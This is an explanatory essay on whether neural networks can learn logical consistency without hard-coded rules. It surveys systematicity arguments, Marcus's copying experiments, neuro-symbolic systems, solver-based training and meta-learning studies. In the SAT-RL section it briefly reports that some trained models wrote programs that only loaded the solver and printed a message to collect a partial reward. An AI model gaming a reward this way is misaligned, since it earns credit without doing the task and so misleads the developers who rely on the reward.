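# Whether neural networks can learn to be logically consistent without built-in rules

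## What logical consistency is, and what counts as a hard-coded rule

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, which a computer sets by working through examples. Logic is the study of which statements follow from which others. The two were long the basis of rival approaches to artificial intelligence. From the mid-1950s to the mid-1990s, most AI researchers wrote knowledge and rules into their programs by hand. For example, MYCIN, a program from the 1970s, used about 450 such rules to diagnose blood infections. Today's leading systems, including the language models behind chatbots, are neural networks, and most contain no handwritten rules of logic. Researchers disagree about whether such systems can still learn to reason validly and stop contradicting themselves. They disagree partly about the evidence and partly about words, because "consistent"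 and "rule" each have several meanings.

### Entailment, validity and truth

A proposition is what a declarative sentence states, and it is either true or false. A set of premises entails a conclusion when the conclusion must be true if all the premises are. *The scope of logic*, a chapter of the Open Logic Project's introductory textbook, defines this as the absence of a counterexample, which is a case where all the premises are true and the conclusion is not. An argument is valid if its premises entail its conclusion. For example, if either the butler or the gardener did it, and the butler didn't, then the gardener did. But from "if the driver did it, the maid didn't" and "the maid didn't do it", it does not follow that the driver did, since someone else may be guilty.

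Validity is different from truth. "Oranges are either fruit or musical instruments; oranges are not fruit; so oranges are musical instruments" is a valid argument with a false conclusion. "London is in England; Beijing is in China; so Paris is in France" contains only true statements but is invalid. Logicians call a valid argument "sound" if all its premises are true. Anyone who tests a network has to distinguish validity from truth. A model that answers "Paris is in France" from memory hasn't inferred anything. If a model calls the oranges argument invalid, it has made a logical mistake, even if it knows that oranges are fruit.

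Most modern accounts also require validity to depend on form. *Logical Consequence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of Peter, who is Greg's mother's brother's son and therefore Greg's cousin. If the premise is true, the conclusion must be too, but only because of what "cousin" means. The butler argument stays valid whatever words replace "butler" and "gardener". Language models learn a lot about which words belong together, so a test in everyday vocabulary may measure that knowledge rather than reasoning from form. To test for form, the experimenter needs words that don't hint at the answer.

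The same encyclopedia entry describes two mathematical treatments of validity. In the first, an argument is valid if no possible interpretation of its words provides a counterexample. In the second, it is valid if a proof made of small approved steps leads from the premises to the conclusion. A network could in principle judge every argument correctly by the first standard without anything inside it corresponding to the steps of a proof. Much of the debate about learned logic is about whether that would be good enough.

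Entailment holds between statements whether or not anybody notices it. Inference is the activity of drawing a conclusion, and a reasoner can do it well or badly. Some good inferences are inductive rather than strictly valid, meaning that the premises support the conclusion but don't guarantee it. For example, it has snowed in Calgary every winter so far, so it will probably snow there next winter, but a winter without snow remains possible. Training a network is also inductive, since it goes from a finite number of examples to a general way of responding. Whatever a network learns about deduction therefore comes without a deductive guarantee, and good results on the examples don't establish how it will respond to the next problem.

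### Consistency

A set of statements is logically consistent when they can all be true together. The Open Logic Project's *Other logical notions* calls such statements "jointly possible" and illustrates the idea with a wild animal park. Suppose someone says that the park has at least four giraffes, that it has no more than two Martians, and that every giraffe there is a Martian. Any two of these statements can be true together, but all three cannot. A tester who compares a model's answers two at a time can therefore miss an inconsistency. With twenty answers, all 190 pairs could be consistent even though the twenty answers cannot all be true together.

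Consistency is also a weaker requirement than truth. People call a language model consistent when its answers could all be true together, so a consistent model could still be wrong about almost everything.

### A worked example

The simplest useful kind of rule is the definite clause, which has the form "if A1 and A2 and ... An, then B", with no negation and no "or". Here are three of them, about a shop at night:

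1. If the alarm is on and the window is open, then the siren sounds.
2. If the siren sounds, then the guard wakes.
3. If the guard wakes and the dog barks, then the police come.

We can add two facts: the alarm is on, and the window is open. Forward chaining applies every rule whose conditions all hold, adds the conclusions to the known facts, and repeats until nothing new follows.

| Round | Rule applied | New conclusion |
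|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rule 1, from the two facts | The siren sounds |
| 2 | Rule 2, from round 1 | The guard wakes |
| 3 | None: rule 3 also needs the dog to bark | Nothing, so the procedure stops |

The result is a set of four propositions. It does not include the proposition that the police come, because the rules and facts leave open whether they do. *Propositional Definite Clauses*, a section of a textbook on artificial intelligence, proves that the procedure is sound, meaning that it derives only what the clauses entail, and complete, meaning that it derives every proposition they entail. The procedure also takes little computation, because each rule needs to fire at most once. A short program can therefore write thousands of such puzzles with correct answers attached, which makes them convenient for training and testing networks.

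Definite clauses on their own can never contradict each other. They have no means of denying anything, so a world in which every proposition is true satisfies all of them, as *Proving by Contradiction*, from the same textbook, points out. To get a contradiction somebody has to add a denial. Suppose the morning log reads: the guard did not wake. Forward chaining has already derived that he did. Classical logic, the standard system of the textbooks, now allows this proof:

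1. The guard woke. (Derived above.)
2. Either the guard woke or Lisbon is in Norway. (From line 1, since an "or" statement is true if one side of it is.)
3. Lisbon is in Norway. (From line 2 and the log, which rules out the first side.)

Line 3 repeats the butler argument. Any other sentence could replace the one about Lisbon, including "Lisbon is not in Norway", so the contradictory premises entail everything. Logicians call this the principle of explosion. It also follows more directly from the definition of validity. An argument is valid if there is no case in which its premises are all true and its conclusion is false. Contradictory premises can never all be true, so every argument from them is valid.

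This result seems wrong to most people, and some logicians agree; they have built paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not entail every statement. Even an ordinary program does not necessarily derive every statement from a contradiction, because what it can derive depends on which rules of inference it applies. The textbook's extension of definite clauses lets a programmer state that certain propositions cannot all be true together. Forward chaining on the alarm example would then derive a special symbol for "false", but it would never derive the statement about Lisbon, because it has no rule for introducing an "or".

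### How a network learns

An artificial neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and passes the sum through a fixed function. During training a computer runs an example through the network and compares the output with the wanted one. The size of the error, as a single number, is the loss L. For each weight w the computer works out how a small change would affect L, and then shifts the weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

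w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is a small step size. It does this over and over, on very many examples. To teach a network the alarm puzzle in this way, one would supply thousands of puzzles with the answers "yes" or "no". Nobody would tell it what "if" means.

A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It can be trained on any document, because the correct prediction at each point is the word that comes next. Developers usually train the model further to follow instructions. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in layers. In each layer, every position in the text can draw on information from other positions, and learned weights determine how much each one contributes. The number of layers is fixed, but a chain of deductions can be any length, and researchers have developed theory about what a transformer can compute within that limit.

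A chain of thought is the intermediate reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. Each sentence becomes part of the text the model uses to predict the next one. On the alarm puzzle, the model might write that the siren sounds, then that the guard wakes, adding conclusions to the text much as forward chaining adds them to the set of known facts.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Language models that have learned to produce a long chain of thought, usually in this way, are called reasoning models. For the alarm puzzle, the checking program could be the forward-chaining procedure. But if it checks only the final answer, a lucky guess earns as much reward as a correct derivation.

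### Three abilities that come apart

People who ask whether a network "is logical" may mean any of three things. One is whether it draws valid inferences, as when the model concludes from the rules and the two facts that the guard wakes.

Logical consistency also means keeping separate answers compatible. If a model says in one conversation that the guard wakes, it should not say in another that he stays asleep. Skill at inference does not guarantee this. If a model is right 95% of the time on each of the two questions, with independent errors, its answers clash whenever exactly one is wrong. This happens in 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5% of cases, nearly twice the error rate on either question. A model can also avoid contradicting itself without inferring anything, by repeating the given facts and declining to answer anything else, provided those facts are consistent.

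Logical consistency can also mean responding sensibly to contradictory premises. In classical logic, a contradiction entails every statement, so a flawless classical reasoner given the alarm rules and the guard's log could validly conclude that Lisbon is in Norway. A sensible person would instead doubt one of the premises and consider, for example, that the window might have been shut. Harman (1984) argued that reasoning should not be identified with proof, because reasoning is a procedure for revising beliefs, which removes beliefs as well as adding them. An older view, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normative Status of Logic* traces in the work of Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, treats the laws of logic as prescriptions for all thinking. I think Harman's view is better on this point, since logic can establish that the rules, the facts and the log are not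 all true together, but not which of them to give up.

*Proving by Contradiction* describes how a program can help find the possible sources of a contradiction. The programmer marks some propositions as assumptions, and the program records which of them it used to derive "false". If it used the assumptions that the alarm is on and that the window is open, and the rules and the log are beyond doubt, then at least one of the two assumptions is false. The textbook's example is a house where three switches are up but two lights are dark, which contradicts the assumption that every component works. Either a single circuit breaker is broken or one of six pairs of faults has occurred, which makes seven minimal explanations, and choosing among them takes knowledge of the house.

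### Where the rules can come from

A hard-coded rule is a rule of inference that people write into a system, rather than one the system learns from data. The three sentences about the alarm are premises, which any reasoner may read, and not rules in this sense. The rule of inference is the step from "if A, then B" and A to the conclusion B. People can supply that step in four ways, listed here from most to least explicit.

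- **In the architecture.** A programmer builds the step into the machinery. In one kind of neuro-symbolic system, which joins a neural network to explicit symbols, rules or a logic solver, the network translates English sentences into clauses and a forward-chaining program derives the conclusions. The rule is at work every time somebody uses the system.
- **In the training objective.** The developer adds a penalty to the loss for answers that break a law of logic. If p(A) is the probability the network gives to A, the penalty might be (p(A) + p(not A) − 1)², which is zero only when the two probabilities add up to one. For a case where A entails B it might be the amount by which p(A) exceeds p(B). Once training ends the penalty is gone, and only its effect on the weights remains.
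- **In a program that labels or rewards answers.** A forward-chaining program marks the network's answers right or wrong. The program contains the rule, but the network receives only verdicts, and many different ways of answering could fit the verdicts it has received.
- **In human text alone.** Nobody writes a rule for the network's benefit. The training text nevertheless includes proofs, legal arguments, quarrels in which one person catches another in a contradiction, and logic textbooks that state the rules outright.

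Whether a network can be consistent "without built-in rules" depends on where in this list hard-coding begins. If only rules in the architecture count, an ordinary transformer has no hard-coded logic however its developers trained it, and the question becomes how well it reasons. A penalty in the training objective is a borderline case, because a person wrote the law down but the finished network contains no copy of it. If a checking program also counts, a reasoning model rewarded by a logic solver got its rules from outside, and its success is weak evidence about learning without them. If human text counts too, no language model trained on ordinary writing could answer the question, but by that standard a person who learned to argue from books and other people also has built-in rules.

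## The case that logical rules must be built in

People who hold that rules must be built in usually mean built into the architecture, the first and most explicit of the four places listed above. They accept that a network can learn to answer logic puzzles correctly, but argue that nothing makes a network without symbols and variables treat all arguments of the same form alike, so it may start to fail at a point its users cannot foresee. This argument comes from a dispute in psychology about connectionism, a programme that became popular in the 1980s and modelled the mind as a network of simple units.

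### The argument from systematicity

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), compared two theories of how minds represent things. On the theory they called Classical, a thought has parts, as a sentence does, and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. On the Connectionist theory, as they understood it, a thought is the activity of a unit or a group of units. Researchers may label a unit "John loves the girl", but the label makes no difference to what the network does. Their main argument has five steps:

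1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
2. This holds for everyone, so it needs an explanation.
3. The Classical theory explains it. If both thoughts consist of the same parts and follow the same rules of combination, whoever can form one can form the other.
4. The Connectionist theory does not explain it. The units for the two thoughts share no parts, so a network can have either one without the other.
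5. Therefore the mind, at the level where it represents the world, is not a Connectionist network.

Fodor and Pylyshyn supported the first step by imagining someone who learns English from a phrase book. That person might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. No native speaker has that gap. Their older argument relied on the unlimited number of sentences a person could in principle understand, but connectionists rejected that premise. Systematicity was harder to reject because it concerns short sentences that people actually use.

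The same argument applies to inference. P follows from "P and Q" and also from "P and Q and R". A Classical system draws both conclusions with one operation that detaches a part from a structure. In a Connectionist network, the two premises are separate units, and each needs its own connection to the unit for P. Such a network could draw the inference from premises with one, three or five parts and fail on those with two, four or six. Fodor and Pylyshyn suggested that it could even draw the inference only from premises it acquired on Tuesdays. They called minds with such gaps "punctate" and held that none exist.

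Fodor and Pylyshyn also argued that words must keep their meaning from one premise to the next. For example, turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, so turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference is valid only if "slower than" stands for the same relation throughout. Some connectionists held that a word's representation shifts with context and that a family resemblance between the versions is enough. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that nobody had found a kind of resemblance that would guarantee the conclusion. The point still matters because in a transformer, the numbers that represent a word depend on the words around it.

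An engineer can make sure that a network has both units in every such pair. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that this only stipulates systematicity, whereas a theory of the mind has to name a mechanism that produces it. In their view, the only known mechanism was Classical architecture, though they accepted that a network could implement it, much as a computer's circuits implement a program. *Systematicity redux*, a later article on the dispute, presents the result as a dilemma for connectionists. Connectionists have no adequate theory of the mind if their networks cannot explain systematicity, and no alternative to the Classical theory if the networks explain it by implementing a language of thought.

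The argument's first premise is about people, and for inference Fodor and Pylyshyn supported it with examples rather than experiments. They also allowed that a mind might manage a short argument and fail on a longer one of the same form, so a drop in a network's accuracy on longer problems doesn't by itself show that it lacks a general rule. The fourth step, that the architecture permits gaps, is the most open to objection, because a trained network could still have none. Connectionists have replied that training can supply the missing mechanism, and Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni later tested networks for systematicity directly.

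### Why a network failed to copy a digit

The psychologist Gary Marcus turned the argument into a claim about learning. In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), he began with an inference that people make easily: "if glork then frum; glork; therefore frum". People can make it without knowing what a glork is, because they only have to copy whatever follows "then" into the conclusion. In this respect, a rule of inference is a function over variables, which has to work for contents the reasoner has never met. The simplest such function is identity, where the output is the same as the input.

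Marcus trained a network with ten input, ten hidden and ten output units to copy ten-digit binary numbers. When he trained it on all 1,024 numbers, it learned the task. He then trained a network on only the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so it never saw a 1 in the last place. On odd numbers, it copied the other digits but gave 0 for the last one. *Relations between Variables* (Marcus, 2003) describes a smaller version with four digits, in which the network typically answered 1111 with 1110. Changing the number of hidden units, the number of layers, the learning rate or the order of the examples did not help.

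The reason lies in the training rule. For a connection into an output unit, the general formula in the previous section becomes

change in w = η · (t − o) · o(1 − o) · a

where a is the activity of the unit that sends the signal, o is the output the network gave and t is the output it should have given. Two consequences follow.

- **On the input side**, the last digit is 0 in every training example. The formula for connections that leave an input unit also contains the factor a, so here every change is zero. These connections keep the random weights they started with.
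- **On the output side**, the formula mentions only the target of one output unit. The last unit's target is 0 in every example, so training pushes it towards 0. That the other nine units have all learned to copy has no influence on the weights that feed into it.

More training on even numbers can't fix this, because in binary they all end in 0. Training on odd numbers in a different task didn't fix it either. Marcus first trained a network to copy all the numbers, odd and even, so that every unit had been active. He then trained it to reverse the digits of even numbers only, and it failed to reverse odd ones.

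Marcus pointed out that the network's answer isn't a mistake in any absolute sense. The last digit of the output was never 1 in the training data, so "copy nine digits and write 0" fits those data as well as "copy everything" does. His complaint was that people choose to copy everything. For adults he relied on informal testing, which is weak evidence, but his work with seven-month-old infants is stronger. The infants listened for two minutes to invented sentences that followed one pattern, such as "ga na ga", and then heard sentences made of new syllables. Marcus reports that they looked longer when the new sentences broke the pattern, which suggests that they had learned the pattern independently of the syllables.

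Marcus's conclusion was narrower than the claim that networks cannot learn rules. A network of this kind can represent the identity function, since someone could set the weights by hand so that each input unit drives its own output unit, but training didn't find those weights. If a single unit represents the whole number by its level of activity, the network generalizes the function readily because it has only one weight to learn. His proof doesn't apply directly to transformers, because they use the same weights at every position in a text, so what they learn about copying a word in one place is available in another. A vocabulary item that never occurs in training still poses the same problem as the tenth digit, but language models break most unfamiliar words into familiar pieces.

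In the later text, Marcus lists what a system needs to generalize as people do. It must keep variables distinct from their values, represent relations between variables, attach a value to a variable, apply an operation to any value, and learn relations between variables from examples. So Marcus also wanted learning, but in a system that already has variables.

### Logic inside a trainable network

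Several systems try to meet that specification. One is Differentiable Inductive Logic Programming, which Evans and Grefenstette presented in *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2018). Inductive logic programming is an older technique that searches for rules to explain a set of examples. "Differentiable" means that small changes to the system's weights produce small changes in its output, so it can be trained in the same way as a neural network.

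The user supplies known facts, examples of a relation that are labelled true or false, and a template for the kind of rule to look for. Suppose the facts are that Ann is Bob's parent and Bob is Cal's parent, and the relation to learn is "grandparent". The system generates every rule that fits the template. Two of them might be:

- If X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.
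- If X is a parent of Z, then X is a grandparent of Z.

Each candidate has a weight, and the weights determine each candidate's share of the total. The system performs forward chaining with all the candidates at once and mixes their conclusions in proportion to these shares. If only these two candidates exist and they start with equal weights, "Ann is Cal's grandparent" and "Ann is Bob's grandparent" both get the value 0.5. The first statement is labeled true and the second false, so training moves weight to the first rule until the user can read it off as an ordinary definite clause.

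The system learns which rules to use, but forward chaining and the meanings of "if" and "and" are fixed. Because the rule contains variables, it applies to a family that was absent from the examples. Marcus's network could not generalize in this way to its tenth digit. However, the user must know beforehand roughly what form the answer will take. The number of candidate rules also grows very quickly, so Evans and Grefenstette allowed only relations between at most two things and rules with few conditions.

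Logical Neural Networks, which Riegel and colleagues (2020) introduced in a paper of that name, divide the work differently. Here people write the rules, and the network has one unit for each proposition and each "and", "or", "not" or "if" in them. Every proposition has a lower and an upper bound on its truth, between 0 for false and 1 for true. If nothing is known about the window in the alarm example, its bounds are 0 and 1. An "and" unit with two inputs computes

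β − w₁(1 − x₁) − w₂(1 − x₂)

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. With β and both weights equal to 1, this is ordinary "and" when the inputs are exactly 0 or 1. Inputs of 0.9 and 0.8 give 0.7.

Training adjusts the weights, which set how much each condition counts. The layout of the formulas stays fixed, and constraints on the weights can keep each unit behaving like the logical connective it represents. Inference also runs in both directions, from a rule's conditions to its conclusion and back. Suppose a rule states that an alarm and an open window set off the siren. If the alarm is on and the siren is silent, the network can lower the upper bound for "the window is open" to 0. Forward chaining with definite clauses cannot do this. If the rules imply that the guard woke but the log records that the guard did not, the lower bound for "the guard woke" rises above the upper bound. This marks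 a contradiction, which training can penalize.

Both designs treat arguments of the same form alike because someone has supplied the forms. Neither can take a question in ordinary English, so a conversational assistant that used either one would first need something to turn sentences into propositions, relations and rules.

### Leaving the inference to a solver

In the hybrid approach, a language model translates the problem into a logical formula and a solver does the inference. A solver is a program that takes a formula and either finds a way to make it true or proves that none exists. For example, suppose the question is how many ways a factory can pack exactly 50 widgets into boxes of four and boxes of six. The model writes 4x + 6y = 50, with x and y as non-negative whole numbers, and the solver finds the four solutions. Early systems such as SAT-LM and Logic-LM, both from 2023, relied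 on the language model's existing ability to write for solvers.

In *SAT-RL*, Sun and Meel (2026) train the model for this job. It first learns to imitate correct solver programs for 1,260 synthetic problems, then goes through reinforcement learning on 1,575 puzzles from a collection called SAT-Bench. Each puzzle began as a generated logical formula, and a language model put its clauses into English. The model must decide whether all of a puzzle's conditions can hold together, which means judging consistency in the sense of the previous section.

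The reward has four parts. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses slightly more than 1. A readable answer earns 0.1, and so does a program that runs and uses the solver named in the prompt. The model earns another full point for its translation if the formula in its program is logically equivalent to the one behind the puzzle, even if the clauses differ. In one puzzle about three scientists' experiments, the model left out the first of four conditions and still earned the point because two of the others already entailed it.

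The trained model also uses the solver at test time, so the results measure the network and solver together. The test prompt contains only the problem and the answer format, but the model writes a program, receives the solver's output and continues from there. The score of Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with nine billion adjustable values, rose from 33.9% to 59.9% on Enigmata, a collection of 1,901 puzzles of other kinds. Sun and Meel also trained it with ReTool, a method that lets the model run programs but doesn't reward it for using a solver or translating faithfully.

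| Enigmata category (puzzles) | Before training | ReTool | SAT-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (1,901) | 33.9% | 47.9% | 59.9% |
| Logic (180) | 45.0% | 83.3% | 82.8% |
| Arithmetic (120) | 70.0% | 92.5% | 100.0% |
| Code-breaking (120) | 15.0% | 77.5% | 100.0% |
| Graphs (220) | 37.3% | 55.9% | 59.5% |
| Grids (539) | 42.7% | 38.6% | 53.4% |
| Search (320) | 23.8% | 41.6% | 45.6% |
| Sequences of moves (402) | 18.4% | 22.9% | 46.0% |

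ReTool accounts for 14 of the 26 points gained, and SAT-RL has no advantage over ReTool in the category of logic problems proper. The figures also come from one answer per puzzle and from the best of three training runs, chosen by its score on SAT-Bench. Claude Sonnet 5 reached 72.5% without SAT-RL. The experiment is good evidence that a small model can learn to use solvers and benefit from them on new kinds of puzzle, but weak evidence that built-in rules are necessary, because Sun and Meel did not train the same model on the same puzzles without tools.

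The weak point of every such hybrid is the translation. If it is wrong, the solver draws valid conclusions from the wrong premises. One of Sun and Meel's examples is a puzzle that asks for exactly one star in each row and column of a grid, with no two stars touching. The model's first program required a star in every row, and the next line forbade a star in any cell of a row. The solver correctly reported that this program had no solution. The model tried again only because the puzzle was supposed to have a solution. If the question had been whether a solution exists, "no" would have seemed a plausible answer. On the retry, the model wrongly identified the rule about touching stars as the likely error, but happened to remove the real one when it rewrote the rule about rows.

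Sun and Meel found that after full training, 94.0% of the formulas the model translated from SAT-Bench puzzles were equivalent to the originals. Without the reward for equivalence, the share fell to 80.6%, and some programs only loaded the solver and printed a message, which was enough to earn the 0.1 points. The answers were right 97.2% of the time, more often than the formulas, because a wrong formula can still give the right yes-or-no answer.

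These puzzles are also easy to translate because each sentence began as a clause of a formula. A contract or a medical history has no original formula to compare with, so nobody could compute the same reward for it. The solver also doesn't keep separate answers compatible. If a user asks the same question in two wordings, the model translates each one separately, and the solver does not compare the translations.

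## The case that inference can be learned from examples

In a hybrid system, the solver depends on a formula that a trained network wrote. People who think inference can be learned argue that if training can teach a network to turn a sentence into a formula, it might also teach the network what follows from the sentence. This would remove the risk of writing the wrong formula. Both sides agree that some network could do this, but they disagree about whether training would find that network and whether it would treat new arguments the same way as the ones it was trained on.

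### Logical functions from simple units

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of simple units can compute every function of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". Each unit outputs 1, meaning true, if the weighted total of its inputs reaches a threshold, and 0, meaning false, if it doesn't.

- An AND unit has two inputs with weights 1 and 1, and a threshold of 2. The total reaches 2 only if both inputs are 1.
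- A NOT unit has one input with weight −1, and a threshold of 0. An input of 0 gives a total of 0, so the unit outputs 1. An input of 1 gives −1, so it outputs 0.

AND and NOT are enough to build the other logical connectives. For example, "A or B" is the same as "not (not A and not B)". A single AND unit can implement the first rule of the alarm puzzle, with the alarm and the window as inputs and the siren as output. That output can feed another unit for the guard, so a network with enough layers can carry out forward chaining for a fixed set of clauses.

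In this construction a person picks the weights, but a unit can also learn them with a simple training rule. If the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1, the rule adds the inputs to the weights and lowers the threshold by 1. If the unit outputs 1 when it should output 0, the rule does the opposite. Suppose both weights start at 0, the threshold starts at 1, and the examples of "and" come in the order both true, only the first true, only the second true, neither true. After five passes the weights are 1 and 2 and the threshold is 3. These numbers differ from the ones above but compute the same function. This problem is very easy, though, because the four examples cover every possible case. Arguments can have any content and any length, so a network that learns inference has to generalize beyond its examples.

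### Smolensky's reply to the systematicity argument

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network could have a unit for "John loves the girl" without one for "the girl loves John". Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist, replied in the late 1980s that this applies only to networks that give each thought its own unit. If a thought is a pattern of activity over many units, the pattern can be a combination of other patterns.

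He worked out a way of combining them, the tensor product. Every person and every role has a vector, which is a list of numbers. To put a person in a role, multiply each number in one vector by each number in the other, which gives a grid of products. Then add up the grids for all the people in the thought. If John is (1, 0), the girl is (0, 1), the role of lover is (1, 0) and the role of loved one is (0, 1), "John loves the girl" becomes:

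| | Lover | Loved one |
|---|---|---|
| John | 1 | 0 |
| The girl | 0 | 1 |

"The girl loves John" has the 1s in the other two cells. The same four units represent both thoughts, so a network that can represent one can represent the other. The network identifies the lover by multiplying the grid by the vector for "lover", which here picks out the first column. The weights for this step are the same whoever the lover is. In Smolensky's general scheme, the vectors are longer and have few zeros, so each unit helps represent many people.

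Fodor and Brian McLaughlin answered in 1990 that a sentence contains its words, whereas Smolensky's sum doesn't literally contain the patterns that went into it, so those patterns can't cause anything. This objection seems weak as an argument about whether networks can reason, because the network can recover the lover and act on the result. Their better objection was that Smolensky had shown how a network could be systematic but not why it would have to be. Smolensky chose the roles and the method of combination himself, so his reply doesn't show whether a network would learn anything similar through training.

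Representing items as patterns spread over many units can also avoid the obstacle that Marcus found, where one input unit was never active in training. If each item is a random pattern over all the units, every connection gets some training. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) reports that networks given such patterns learned to tell whether two items were the same, even for items absent from the training data.

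### Networks that learned entailment from labelled pairs

*Recursive Neural Networks Can Learn Logical Semantics* (Bowman, Potts and Manning, 2014) tested directly whether a network could learn entailment and contradiction. The network received two expressions and had to choose which of seven relations held between them, including entailment, equivalence, negation (exactly one of the two holds) and alternation (the two can't both hold, but neither has to, as with "turtle" and "warthog").

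The network first turned each expression into a vector. It followed the grammatical structure, merging the vectors of two neighbouring parts into one with the same learned weights each time, until a single vector represented the whole expression. Another layer compared the two expressions' vectors and chose a relation. Bowman and colleagues tried a plain version and a "tensor" version, which also multiplied entries of the two vectors together.

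In the first experiment, the expressions were 80 invented names for sets. Each name started as a random vector, so it contained no information about how the sets were related. The researchers trained the networks on 3,200 relations and tested them on 2,960 others that followed from the first group. For example, if set 1 lies inside set 51 and set 51 lies inside set 3, then set 1 must lie inside set 3. The tensor version was right 99.6% of the time and the plain version 94.0%. Always choosing the most common relation would have scored 53.8%.

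The second experiment used formulas made of "and", "or", "not" and six variables. Training formulas had at most four of these connectives, and test formulas had up to twelve. Both versions scored above 98% on new formulas within the training range, but accuracy fell gradually as formulas got longer than that. The tensor version did better on short formulas but fell faster, which suggested to Bowman and colleagues that it had learned many particular short structures rather than a general way to combine parts.

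Another test used sentences with quantifiers, such as "most turtles swim" and "no turtles move". The tensor version scored 99.7%, but a baseline that only added up the word vectors, ignoring their order, scored 93.9%, which makes the result less impressive.

The networks had help from a program that computed the correct labels by checking every combination of true and false, and they were also given the grammatical structure of each formula. They therefore had to learn what "and" and "not" do, but not how the words in a formula are grouped. But they received no rules of inference, and the first two experiments left little room for guessing from familiar words.

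### Practice at combining words

Nearly a decade later, Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, took up Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge with a transformer. They invented a small language in which instructions stand for rows of coloured circles. "Dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" is red red red. "Wif blicket dax" is green red green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "dax kiki lug" is blue red. "Blicket" is applied before "kiki", so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue green red green.

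Following these instructions requires the ability that Marcus thought his network lacked, even though it doesn't involve drawing conclusions. "Fep" has to triple whatever comes before it, just as the inference from "if glork then frum" has to carry over whatever follows "then".

Twenty-five people studied 14 examples and then interpreted 10 new instructions, giving the exact answer 80.7% of the time. This is lower than Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of the mind might suggest. Many of the errors were not random. In about a quarter of them, people translated each word into exactly one circle, as if words like "fep" named colours. This counts against a reply Fodor and Pylyshyn could make, that people know the rules and slip in applying them.

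Lake and Baroni trained their network on 100,000 episodes. For each one, a program made up a new language of this kind, with four colour words and three words that worked like "fep" or "kiki". The network received the study examples and a new instruction as input, and training adjusted the weights to bring its answer closer to the target. Memorizing meanings didn't help, since "dax" might mean red in one episode and work like "kiki" in the next. The network had to get better at working out meanings from a few examples, which is called meta-learning.

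For the test, the researchers fixed the network's weights and gave it the language that people had studied, which had not been among its training episodes. In the most systematic of ten training runs, the network gave the exact answer 82.4% of the time when they sampled its answers according to its own probabilities, and every time when they took its most probable answer. On outputs longer than any in the study examples, the sampled answers were right 77.8% of the time, against 72.5% for people. The overall score of 82.4% is close to people's 80.7% partly by design, because the training targets included the kinds of errors people make, at about the same rates. The perfect score is better evidence that the network could combine words systematically.

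Meta-learning also worked on part of SCAN, a standard test in which a network translates commands into actions. In one version, the training data contain a single example of "jump", and the test uses commands such as "jump around right twice and walk thrice". A transformer got 99.27% of these commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with meta-learning. But the network with meta-learning got every answer wrong when commands required longer outputs than those in training.

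One objection is that rules generated all the episodes. A program wrote each language as a set of rules with variables and used them to compute the targets. Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), in *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, describe the experiment as building compositionality and variable binding into the training curriculum, which is fair. The source of the rules in this case is the program that labels the answers.

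The network's input never included the rules, however, and its architecture was a standard transformer with about 1.4 million adjustable values. So the experiment counts against the claim that a network needs variables in its architecture to be systematic. People also learn formal subjects through exercises with marked answers, and Lake and Baroni mention that mathematics, logic and programming take years of education. They also state a more serious limit themselves. The method works only when a new episode resembles the training episodes, though the particular items in it can be new.

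### Logic without a designed curriculum

A stronger claim is that networks would learn logic even from experience that nobody had designed to teach it. One test of this used a game that psychologists play with animals and young children. A ball is in one of two places, A or B, and the child sees that it isn't in A. A child who then looks in B has used something like "or" and "not".

*Can Neural Networks Learn Implicit Logic from Physical Reasoning?*, a 2023 conference paper, reports that neural networks mostly failed a version of this game. They learned to track objects that passed behind other objects, but they still couldn't infer where the hidden ball was, even after training on a task that had the same logic but looked different. Tests of how well learning transferred between tasks were more hopeful, because the networks did respond to similarities between tasks that required the same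 reasoning. This suggests that they had learned part of the abstraction, but too little to pass the test.

Language models had much more experience to learn from. Loo and colleagues gave several of them a task in which people have to discover what an invented word means. The participant gets a set of one to five objects, such as a medium blue rectangle and a small green circle, labels each one as "wudsy" or not, and then gets the correct labels. This continues for 25 sets. There were 112 rules. Thirty-four needed only propositional logic, such as "blue or small, but not both". The other 78 also needed quantifiers, because they depended on the rest of the set, such as "the only blue object". The models got descriptions of the objects in words, with no special training for the task. These are the scores on the last quarter of the objects, by which time the participants had had many examples:

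| | Propositional rules | Rules with quantifiers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma 7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

A model can label examples correctly without having found the right rule, so Loo and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to state the rule it was using. Its labels fitted the stated rule about 96% of the time. But by the end, the rule it stated was equivalent to the real one for only 44.1% of the propositional rules. A symbolic program with built-in logical operators found an equivalent rule for 82.4%. On the rules with quantifiers, GPT-4 never stated an equivalent rule. For "the only blue object", it gave "small blue rectangle or triangle", which fitted 82% of the labels it had been given.

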